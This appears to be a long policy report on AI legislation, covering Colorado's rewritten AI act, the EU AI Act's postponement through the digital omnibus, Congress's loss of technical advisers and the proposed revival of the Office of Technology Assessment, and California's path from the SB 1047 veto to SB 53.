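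Colorado changed what companies must do, although it could have clarified the 2024 act by keeping its duty and listing tests that satisfied it. The new law covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision. Developers must give the companies that use it technical documentation. Those companies must notify people, explain an adverse decision within 30 days, correct wrong personal data and offer human review. The privacy advocacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that many of the original safety and testing requirements are gone. The 2024 act required companies to look for discrimination before it harmed anyone, while much of the new law helps people after a decision has gone against them.

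The new wording also needs interpreting. The 2024 act allowed but did not require the attorney general to make rules. The 2026 law requires rules on the explanations by January 1, 2027, the day the duties begin, which leaves companies little or no time to prepare. The attorney general's department issued an interim draft on October 6, 2026, and said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) replied that this statement does not bind the department and asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. Crenshaw also wanted a narrower rule on when a system counts as having influenced a decision.

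A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the start of Colorado's new, narrower law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). As of November 20, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the start date as January 1, 11 months later than the date in the 2024 act.

### The EU's late chapter on general-purpose models

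The European Commission published its proposal, with an impact assessment, in April 2021. The proposal classified AI systems mainly by their intended use, banning a few uses and putting heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because they have no single intended use. The same model can write a poem or rank job candidates. The Council and Parliament added a chapter on these models during negotiations, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains.

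EU lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI models to the AI Act late. The Council adopted its position in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and left the detailed requirements for general-purpose AI to a later Commission act. Parliament adopted its version, which included duties on the models, in June 2023. In November, France, Germany and Italy were still arguing for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Negotiators reached a political agreement on December 8, less than six months after Parliament adopted its version.

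The negotiators agreed on basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if the compute used to train it exceeds a threshold. That threshold was not in any institution's original position, and the 2021 impact assessment did not examine it. The act also created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise on these models, but the panel was formed too late to advise on the chapter. The legislative process took more than three years, of which negotiators had a few months to work on the rules for the most capable models.

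The rules for general-purpose models started on time, on August 2, 2025, while the high-risk rules, which the Commission had studied from the beginning, were delayed. One difference was that the Commission could point companies to a code of practice for complying with the general-purpose rules. As of October 2026, it had not requested technical standards for those models. The on-time start does not show that the chapter on general-purpose models is accurate. The Commission could not fine model providers in the first year, so the rules have had little testing in disputes.

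### Standards that missed the deadline

The act's high-risk duties are broad, such as the requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these duties into procedures that engineers can follow. The law presumes that a company meeting a published standard complies with the duties the standard covers.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write the standards by April 2025, according to European Parliament Research. Parliament had not yet adopted its position, and the political agreement was seven months away, so the committees had to start work on requirements that could still change. They missed the April deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, two months after most of the high-risk duties were originally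 due to begin. Other standards had been through public consultation that spring or were awaiting final approval, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

The drafters of the AI Act knew that standards might be late, and they let the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies failed to deliver. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, the common specifications were also late, as were guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the act. The original act had still given the duties a fixed start date. If negotiators had made that date depend on the standards, the duties would have waited for them without a new law.

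### The digital omnibus

The European Commission proposed the postponement on November 19 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). It wanted the high-risk duties to start a set time after it confirmed that the supporting standards and guidance were ready, or by a final date even if they were not. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around these more easily, but the same problem could recur if the standards are not ready by then.

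The Council gave final approval on June 29, 2026, and the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on July 24 (Garrigues, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*). It took effect on July 27, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
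| Duties for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law, such as toys and lifts | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

By delaying the start date 16 months, legislators also enlarged the group of high-risk systems that may never have to comply. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies, provided the company had already lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of the same type and model. For example, a company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the new duties unless the design changes significantly. Systems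 intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

The omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff in AI, moved machinery largely under its own safety law and narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. The European Union's legislators admitted in the preamble that providers could not tell from the old definition whether their systems were covered. Under the new text, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. But the text keeps the other half of the old definition, which covers any component whose failure endangers them. AI that sends lifts to different floors to shorten waiting times, for example, has no safety function, but it could still be a safety component if a malfunction could hurt someone.

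### Lobbying, politics and slow standards

Late standards are the best explanation for the EU's delay. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet the high-risk duties in August 2026, before any harmonised standard existed. But late standards do not explain the weaker training duty, which did not depend on them. Legislators had to pass the omnibus quickly, before August 2, and they used it to make other changes too.

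The deal also followed pressure from businesses and some governments, according to Europeans TODAY's *EU lawmakers back delay to high-risk AI rules* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. A campaign group complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the committee writing the standards. The Ombudsman's decision of November 25, 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration by the Commission but suggested ways to make the process more transparent. Because the inquiry was about openness and accountability, it does not settle whether companies slowed the standards down.

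Business groups in Colorado opposed the act from the start and lost in 2024, so their opposition alone cannot explain why the legislature changed course in 2026. By then they could warn about a start date, and the governor had wanted changes since signing the act. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists 23 witnesses at the Senate hearing on the replacement. Twelve supported it, including the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association. Ten wanted amendments, the working group's facilitator was neutral, and nobody opposed it outright. This looks more like a compromise than a victory for one industry, although consumer groups may have accepted the bill for fear of getting something weaker.

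The politics also changed, although Democrats held both chambers in Colorado throughout and Rodriguez sponsored both laws. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) points to scrutiny from the federal government and the governor. Polis's doubts date from May 2024, before the Trump administration took office, so federal pressure did not start the rewrite, though it may have helped finish it.

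Legislators in Brussels gave competitiveness as a reason for some of the changes. But Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. The new bans and the wider powers that the omnibus gave the EU's AI Office also don't fit well with a simple turn toward deregulation.

More drafting time in Colorado might have exposed the agencies' costs and the need for mandatory rules. It would not necessarily have settled how far companies should answer for discrimination they did not intend, since legislators had another year after the act passed and still could not agree on that. In the EU, more negotiating time might have improved the chapter on general-purpose models, which was added late, but the high-risk rules needed a start date that allowed for delays in the standards.

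### How to tell a technical fault from a political reversal

An amending law can fix mistakes and change policy at once, so it helps to judge each change separately:

1. Compare the old and new texts and list the changes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does this for the EU by marking every addition and deletion.
2. Find the reason legislators gave for each change, preferably in the law's preamble or the sponsors' statements. Lawyers and lobbyists may give a different reason afterwards.
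3. Ask whether the new text solves that problem and whether it goes further than the problem required. Defining an unclear duty suggests a technical repair, while removing the duty suggests a change of policy.
4. Look for warnings from before the law passed. A warning that named the provision and explained how it would fail is good evidence of a technical fault.

The first three steps give these results for some of the main changes:

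| Change | Reason legislators gave | What the new text does | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties postponed | Standards, guidance and national authorities were late | Allows more time, but the new dates do not depend on standards | Technical fault in the timetable |
| EU "safety component" redefined | Providers could not tell what it covered | Clarifies half of the definition | Drafting fault, partly fixed |
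| EU staff training duty weakened | It burdened companies, especially small ones | Weakens the duty for companies of every size | Political choice |
| EU ban on sexual images added | "Nudification" apps had spread | Bans the systems directly | Law overtaken by technology |
| Colorado duty of care removed | Sponsors wanted a law less onerous for business | Removes the duty without defining it | Political choice |

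*Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), from the Colorado Senate Democrats, gives the sponsors' reason for changing the state's duty of care. That reason fits the new text better than the law firm's explanation that the old standard was vague.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained in 2024 that nobody had properly assessed the Colorado act's effects. In October 2026 Crenshaw made a similar complaint about the costs of the new rules, despite the months of work behind the replacement law. Because opponents complained about both laws, their complaints are little evidence of which one was badly drafted. Polis's objection about intent was much more specific, but it concerned the policy question of whom the law should hold responsible. The AI Act's provision for substitute specifications is better evidence of a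 technical fault, because it shows that the drafters foresaw late standards and still fixed the start date.

A lack of warnings about a bill is stronger evidence that the bill is sound when people had time to study it. Outsiders had three years to study the high-risk rules in the EU's proposal. In Colorado, the House amended the bill on the day it passed, so an expert who read it the week before would not have seen those changes.

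## Technical staff and advisers inside the legislature

A technical adviser on the Colorado legislature's staff could have read the House's last-day changes to the AI bill within the hour, but few legislatures employ anyone who knows how developers build and test AI models. Congress had an office of technical experts from 1972 to 1995, and in October 2026 five U.S. House members introduced a bill to bring it back.

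### What Congress has lost

Legislative capacity is the staff, expertise, time and support agencies that a legislature has for understanding and writing law. By headcount, Congress has much less of it than it once did. Committee staffs are about 40% smaller than in 1980, according to Noveck's testimony to a House subcommittee, *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Budget Office are together about 45% smaller than in the mid-1970s.

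Neither figure counts technical experts. The 45% figure is out of date because Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, took it from a May 2017 post, so it excludes everyone the agencies have hired since. The committee figure seems to be based only on House data.

Maya Kornberg and Martha Kinsella give figures with a later baseline in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. From 1994 to 2015, GAO lost nearly 35% of its staff and CRS lost more than 27%. The House science committee's staff shrank by nearly 45% from 1994 to 2016. GAO has since rebuilt some technical strength. Its technology team grew from 49 people in 2019 to 157 in August 2023, about a twentieth of the agency's staff, but the team covers every technology Congress asks about.

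In a 2016 survey of senior aides that Kornberg and Kinsella cite, 81% said access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise was "very important", but only 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had. The other 76% must include some who were fairly satisfied, and the question covered all policy areas. The survey also predates the current rush of AI bills, which has probably widened the gap on technical subjects.

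Kornberg and Kinsella link the shortage to specific mistakes. In 2009 Congress passed a law to digitize medical records but did not provide for moving them between hospitals, which slowed a $30 billion program. In 2016 a bipartisan draft bill would in effect have banned end-to-end encryption, which keeps messages private from everyone but sender and receiver. Privacy experts outside Congress widely criticized the draft. A specialist on committee staff could have pointed out either problem before the text became public.

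### Whether expert staff improve laws

In *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2020), Jesse Crosson, Geoffrey Lorenz, Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman compared the experience of US House members' legislative staff with the members' effectiveness scores, which depend on how many bills a member sponsors, how far those bills get and how substantial they are. Members with more experienced staff tended to score higher, perhaps partly because effective members attract and keep good aides. The score also rewards passing bills regardless of their quality. A similar score would have counted Colorado's 2024 AI act as a success, although the legislature replaced it before it took effect.

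*Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (2019), by Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray, compared the text of laws that different states had passed on the same subjects. Less professional legislatures, meaning those with less staff, lower pay and shorter sessions, copied more of their text from other states. These features usually go together, so it is hard to tell how much of the copying more staff would prevent. A small legislature may still do well to copy, as several did with the companion-chatbot laws of 2026, if someone on its staff can judge whether the borrowed definitions are sound.

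The Brennan Center for Justice also cites several studies of bills that mention research. In one, bills using research language were 2.2 times as likely as others to get out of committee and 82% more likely to become law. These figures are relative, so if 2% of other bills became law, about 3.6% of bills using research language would. The studies can't show that the research helped, because a sponsor with good staff and a seat on the right committee is more likely both to cite research and to pass a bill. Passing more laws also doesn't mean that lawmaking is better, as Italy's short legislatures showed.

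None of this research measures accuracy, so the case for technical staff rests partly on examples. During the Clean Air Act debates of the 1980s and 1990s, staff of the Office of Technology Assessment wrote a report on air pollution and used computer models to show House and Senate committees what different provisions would do. Kornberg and Kinsella count this among the office's successes. But the 1990 amendments also contained the ozone provision that became outdated within seven years, even though Congress had good technical advice on the law's effects. Advisers who understand air pollution may not think to ask how a clause will work once the science changes, so a committee should ask them directly.

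### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

In the 1960s, congressional committees judging research programs relied on expert witnesses from the same executive branch agencies that would spend the money. Representative Charles Mosher, a Republican, said this left Congress "outmanned and outgunned", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026). Mosher and Emilio Daddario, a Democrat, spent years building support for an office that would work only for Congress. In 1972, Congress passed the law creating it as the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

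A study usually went through these steps:

1. The head of a congressional committee asked for a study.
2. The office's board decided whether to approve it. The board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties.
3. Staff assembled a panel of outside experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another, and consulted them as the work went on.
4. Staff wrote a report that set out options and their likely effects but did not recommend one.
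5. The committee received the full report, and all members of Congress could get a summary.

A report on frontier models might have compared a compute threshold with a list of dangerous abilities, showing which existing systems each would cover and how soon each might need updating, but members would still have had to choose between them. An interview in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* describes leaving such choices to members as a deliberate attempt to avoid the part of a debate that depends on values. It also kept members accountable, because no senator could say that the office had made the decision.

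According to Transformer, the office produced about 750 reports in 23 years, or about 33 a year. It cost $22 million a year when it closed, equivalent to about $45 million today. Dividing the $22 million by the average yearly output gives roughly $670,000 a report. This is only a rough estimate, because the office also gave quick answers and its budget changed over the years.

The Office of Technology Assessment took most of a decade to win the trust of both parties. Erica Goldman's *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the early trouble. By 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Board members also had their own aides working inside it. The board then stopped choosing staff and panel members, and John Gibbons, who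 became director in 1979, kept the office out of partisan fights. In 1984 the Pentagon asked the office to withdraw a paper on missile defense, and it refused.

### Why it closed

House and Senate negotiators agreed on July 27, 1995, to end the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), according to Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. Republicans had just won both chambers after promising smaller government, and cutting Congress's own budget showed they were serious about that promise. The Harvard Ash Center (2024) calls the closure "largely symbolic" as a way to save money. Moran's opinion article *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) blames conservative hostility to a source of information independent of industry.

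Goldman gives a different reason, that too few members ever used the office. She draws on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that advice affects decisions only when it is credible, legitimate and salient, meaning relevant to what the decision-maker needs at that moment. They also found that most efforts to improve one of these qualities weaken the others. Goldman thinks the office was credible and legitimate but never salient enough.

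The two explanations are compatible. Politics explains why Congress was looking for something to cut in 1995, but less well why it closed this office and only reduced the staff of GAO and CRS. CRS answers questions from every member, so any member might miss it. The technology office worked mainly for committee heads, who in the House had all been Democrats for 40 years. The Republicans who took over those committees had not commissioned its past reports and had less reason to defend it.

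Still, low demand is hard to prove. The office averaged 33 reports a year, so committees did keep asking, and nobody can know whether a more widely used office would have survived that year's cuts. Goldman's account is more useful as a warning about design, because if only 20 or 30 powerful members can ask for help, the office's survival depends on who they are.

### The failed attempts to bring it back

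Congress defunded the office but, as MeriTalk points out, never repealed the law that created it. Congress could therefore reopen the office through an ordinary spending bill. In 2019, a House committee approved $6 million for fiscal year 2020, but the final spending law left the money out, according to a letter from Takano, Beyer and Casten (2025) asking for the same amount again.

Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) attributes the failure largely to a review that Congress had ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration. The review found gaps in what GAO and CRS offered, including short and medium-length reports, advice on particular problems, contact with outside experts and early warning of new technologies. It recommended strengthening the two agencies and creating an advisory office. Takano (2024) told a House subcommittee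 that Congress gave the agencies more money but did not create the office.

Mark Takano, a California Democrat, has also sponsored several bills to rename and modernize the old office. The 2019 version had 51 Democratic backers and one Republican, and died in committee (LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019)). The next had 32 Democratic backers and no Republicans, and also died in committee (LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2022)). A revival backed by only one party would start with the problem the original office took most of a decade to solve.

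### Where a committee can get advice now

A committee drafting an AI bill today can get advice from several sources, but none is fast, independent and highly skilled all at once.

GAO's technology team comes closest to the former Office of Technology Assessment. It produced 46 technology assessments and short explainers from 2019 to 2022. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that it was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. GAO's main job is to evaluate programs already running, and a full technology assessment often takes a year or more. The team is also not established by law, so GAO's leaders could shrink it. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) describes a draft bill that would establish it in law.

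CRS is faster and serves every member, but it has to cover all subjects and no longer lends experts to committees. Aides of both parties trust the support agencies. In research that the Brennan Center for Justice cites, even the most ideological aides trusted them twice as much as they trusted outside groups on their own side. This trust takes a long time to build, which is a good reason to strengthen existing agencies before creating a new one.

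The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has tried using AI to clear its backlog of bill summaries. It tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and under 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). CRS director Karen Donfried asked Congress in June for $1.6 million a year to pay for five data scientists and developers and a more specialized, confidential model.

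The 3% figure is weak evidence about current AI. It combines six models over two years, during which developers released several new generations, and a summary that was accurate but failed on another criterion would have counted as a failure. CRS plans to test five more widely used AI tools in fiscal year 2027. Congressional offices already use AI with far less checking. The day before Donfried testified, Representative Anna Paulina Luna had to explain why a summary of one of her amendments contained the words "Claude responded".

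Fellowships bring in people with more recent technical experience. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Outside funders cover most of the cost, so Congress pays little or nothing. Critics object that some of the money and people have ties to the technology industry. Even an honest fellow who hopes to work for an AI company next year may be slow to suggest a rule that the company would strongly oppose. Kosar thinks the fellowships do good overall but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for people it could hire itself.

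Offices that take fellows can reduce the risk of conflicts of interest by publishing who pays the fellows and keeping them off bills that directly affect a funder or former employer. The problem of short placements is harder to fix. A fellow who stays a year may leave before a bill they worked on reaches a vote, taking with them the knowledge of why each definition was chosen.

AI companies know their own models better than anyone, and they will brief a legislator's office within days for free. They also have the most to gain from the resulting legislation. Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million on lobbying last year, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, according to Transformer. The four companies' total, which covers lobbying on all subjects, is slightly more than the last annual budget of the Office of Technology Assessment, adjusted for inflation.

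Some lobbyists bring legislators finished bill text. Kate Kohn of the Federation of American Scientists describes a draft from AI companies that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. An adviser with technical training could ask what test would show, before release, that such a risk was "imminent". Without one, the power would be almost useless, even if it looked strong. A committee should still hear from the companies, but it needs an adviser who can identify what they leave out.

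Committees can also put specific questions to many outside experts at once. In 2019 the House Natural Resources Committee posted a draft of its Environmental Justice for All Act online and worked about half of the comments into the final bill, according to the Brennan Center for Justice. Noveck advises asking where a particular clause is unclear, what evidence supports a change and what wording would be better, because asking "what do you think?" mostly brings in opinions. The British government estimated that 25 analysts took three months to sort 30,000 responses. AI tools can now group similar comments quickly, although staff still have to judge which ones are right and which come from interested parties.

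### Parliamentary offices in Germany and Britain

Germany and Britain kept offices like the one that Congress closed. Germany's Office of Technology Assessment has worked for the Bundestag, the national parliament, since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract, and the Bundestag's research committee oversees its program. This lets the parliament use a large scientific institution without hiring its own experts in every field. Transformer reports that the office published one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That is soon enough to help with a bill that takes a year or more.

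Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, serves both Houses. It is best known for short briefings that outside experts review before publication. Doctoral students write many of them during placements of a few months, which keeps costs low and brings in current knowledge. The briefings explain a technology to members who have to debate it, but they are less suited to checking whether a definition in a bill will work.

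Copying either office would not be enough for Congress. The German and British parliaments mostly leave drafting to ministries, but Congress cannot, so it needs advisers who can comment on wording as well as explain the subject.

The table compares the main choices for a legislature that has to write an AI bill.

| Source of advice | Speed | Cost to the legislature | Independence from industry | Technical skill |
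|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO technology team | Short explainers in months, full assessments often a year or more | Moderate, within GAO's budget | High | Good, but spread over many fields |
| CRS | Days to weeks | Moderate, within CRS's budget | High | Mostly policy and legal analysis |
| Outside-funded fellows | Immediate once in place | Very low | Depends on the funder and the fellow's next job | Often high, but fellows leave |
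| Company briefings | Days | None | None | Highest on the company's own models |
| German parliamentary office | Months | Moderate, under contract | High | High, from a research institute |
| British parliamentary office | Weeks to months | Low | High | Varies, with expert review |

A committee with a month to spare would probably do best to pair a CRS analyst who knows the existing law with a fellow or outside academic who knows the models, and have both check the claims companies make in briefings.

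### The bill to revive the office

Takano introduced the latest revival bill, H.R. 10946, on October 29, 2026, with three other Democrats and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican (U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026)). It would turn the dormant office into a Congressional Office of Technology. Its main provisions, as reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), respond to several of the old office's weaknesses. The bill also differs from the sponsors' previous version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023).

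The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, whereas the 2023 bill asked only for speed. The deadline responds directly to the complaint that members did not find the old office useful. It would suit a committee preparing for a markup but would be too slow for last-minute changes. If Colorado's senators had sent such an office a question on April 24, 2024, the evening their committee replaced the whole AI bill, the answer would have been due on May 8, the day of the final votes.

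A quick answer also can't go through the panel of disagreeing experts that made the old office's reports trustworthy. The 2023 bill would have let staff give briefings and help with legislation without board review, provided they relied on existing research and their own expertise. A similar limit would make sense for quick answers. If a member asks whether 10²⁶ FLOP is a sensible threshold, staff could say within two weeks which known models exceed it, but they should not have to predict in that time how long the threshold will last. The office could give a partial answer on time and say what needs a longer study.

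Scientists and engineers could join the office for up to a year, on leave from universities, companies or research groups. The 2023 bill allowed the same arrangement but left the length of the term to the office's board. Short stays suit AI because someone who was training models last month knows things that a permanent official may have missed. But a person on leave from an AI company still has a job there to return to, so the objection to industry-linked fellows applies more strongly. The office would need to bar such staff from questions that affect their employers. It would also need enough permanent staff to remember why it gave the advice it did, since a year is only half of a two-year Congress.

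The office would also report on emerging trends in science and technology "of national importance". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, supporters expect this deeper work to continue alongside the fast answers. In a small office, the two will compete for staff time. A request due in 14 days usually takes priority over a study due next year, so the director may have to reserve some staff for long projects.

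The new office would have to avoid repeating the work of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Research Service (CRS). This answers the objection that Congress already has technical advisers, but the three agencies would still have to settle who does what. The new office could handle questions about how a technology works and how draft wording would apply to it, CRS could handle existing law, and GAO could handle programs already under way.

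H.R. 10946 does not specify any funding. The latest request was $6 million, about 13% of the last budget of the old Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), adjusted for inflation. If each employee cost $200,000 in pay and overheads, that would cover 30 people. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that a modern equivalent would need closer to $100 million. Bills that create an office often leave its funding to the annual spending laws. But OTA has existed in law without a budget since 1995, and passing H.R. 10946 without funding would leave Congress with another office that exists only in law.

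The 2023 bill would also have let any member request a study, and the office would have tried to take on equal numbers from each party. The board would have reported each year on how many requests it received. These provisions would have widened the office's support and shown early on whether members were using it. If H.R. 10946 lacks them, its sponsors should add them, because they address the reasons Goldman gives for the first office's failure.

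A rival draft, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor, chosen from six candidates who already work at CRS or on GAO's technology team. The advisor would answer requests from any member, lend staff to committees and help them recruit specialists. Starting with people whom both parties already know could save years of building trust. The office would also hold monthly briefings with contributions from technology industry leaders and could use unpaid staff, so it too would need conflict-of-interest rules.

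The advisor would have less political protection than the old office's director. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, who both normally belong to the majority party, would appoint the advisor, and either chamber could remove the advisor by resolution. A majority embarrassed by the advisor's findings could do so within days. A board split evenly between the parties would offer more protection.

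The draft also contains a small cross-reference error. Under a heading about the first appointment, it requires the two leaders to carry out "paragraph (2)" within 90 days of enactment, but paragraph (2) covers the advisor's removal, and the appointment is in paragraph (1). A court would probably see what the drafters meant. A careful reader with no scientific training could have caught the error, and legislatures need that kind of checking as much as they need engineers.

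H.R. 10946 had not advanced past introduction when Will reported on it on November 2. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Even if it passes quickly then, the office will need time to hire people and earn both parties' trust, so the committees writing AI bills in early 2027 will have to work without it. CRS could help those committees sooner by lending them experts again, an option House appropriators have already considered.

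## Expert commissions, and when to act before they report

A legislature without technical staff can appoint an expert commission, a temporary body of specialists who study a single question, recommend law or policy, and then disband. Congress set up one on AI and another on cybersecurity in 2018, and California's governor appointed a similar group on frontier AI in 2024. Commissions take months or years, so lawmakers also have to decide what to pass before the experts report.

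### Choices in designing a commission

The people who appoint a commission are the most likely to act on its advice. California's governor picked the leaders of the state's group, which helped when the resulting bill needed a signature, but the legislature had no say. The federal Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which studied how to defend the country against cyberattacks, included sitting members of both chambers, who could put its proposals into bills themselves. If a governor or president might veto the bill, the legislature should probably share the appointments with that person.

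A commission's mandate should specify the decision lawmakers face, and its deadline should fit the legislative calendar. If a report arrives a week after a state's session ends, lawmakers may be unable to vote on it until the next year. A commission conducting a long study can publish interim recommendations in time for bills already under consideration.

The companies that build frontier models hold much of the evidence about them. California's group had no power to demand it and relied on public material, which was thin. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites a 2024 index in which major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects once in use. A statute can let a commission demand documents on condition that it keeps them confidential. But outsiders can't check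 conclusions that rest on confidential test results, and a commissioner who works for one developer should not see another developer's results.

The people who know the models best often have a financial interest in them. Congress's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had 15 members, including executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). All three companies sell computing services to the government. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) complain that five of the seventeen people who wrote a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy did not disclose their ties to companies. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name them.

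One of the five was Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of the AI company World Labs, who later co-led California's group. The group's report lists only Li's Stanford University affiliation. Li's role at World Labs doesn't show that the advice was biased, but readers needed to know about it to judge for themselves. Disclosure and recusal, the safeguards that suit outside-funded fellows, would suit commissioners too.

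Lawmakers also have to decide whether the commission should write bill text. Both federal commissions published draft legislative language with their recommendations. Draft text saves staff time and forces experts to be precise, but it makes it easy for legislators to adopt policy choices that nobody elected the experts to make. California's group took no position on any bill, and the bill's author decided how to apply its advice.

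### From a veto to a law in California

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The bill would have required developers to put safeguards in place before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have updated the definition of covered models.

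These details come from *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed. The analysis describes the threshold as operations "per second", a measure of speed, but the bill counted the total operations used in training.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted a law informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

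That same month, Newsom asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to prepare a report. They published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and finished in June, less than nine months after the veto. By then, Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53. The dates below come from Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

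| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 28, 2024 | Assembly passes SB 1047 (41–9) |
| September 29, 2024 | Newsom vetoes it |
| January 7, 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| March 18, 2025 | Working group publishes its draft report |
| May 28, 2025 | Senate passes SB 53 (37–0) |
| June 17, 2025 | Working group publishes its final report |
| September 12, 2025 | Assembly passes an amended SB 53 |
| September 13, 2025 | Senate accepts the changes (29–8) |
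| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs it |

The Senate voted unanimously in May for a smaller bill, mainly about whistleblowers and a public computing center. Wiener added the disclosure and incident-reporting duties in July, after the final report came out.

The year's delay did produce evidence. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in June that, even since their March draft, signs had grown that models might help novices make biological and other weapons and that people might lose control of a model. In May, for example, Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed. But developers also released several generations of stronger models during the delay, and California had no frontier AI law in force until January 2026.

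### Which advice entered SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) credits the working group in its opening findings. It adopts much of the group's advice on disclosure and incident reports, but much less of its advice on outside checks.

| Working group's advice | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|
| Focus on risks beyond those of earlier technology, such as search engines | Excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form |
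| Disclose safety practices, security and pre-release tests | Large developers publish their safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| Disclose sources of training data and how people use the models | Not included |
| Support outside testing and protect researchers who do it | Developers report how far they used outside evaluators, but researchers get no legal protection |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers even when a danger breaks no law | Does so, but only for staff who handle safety risks |
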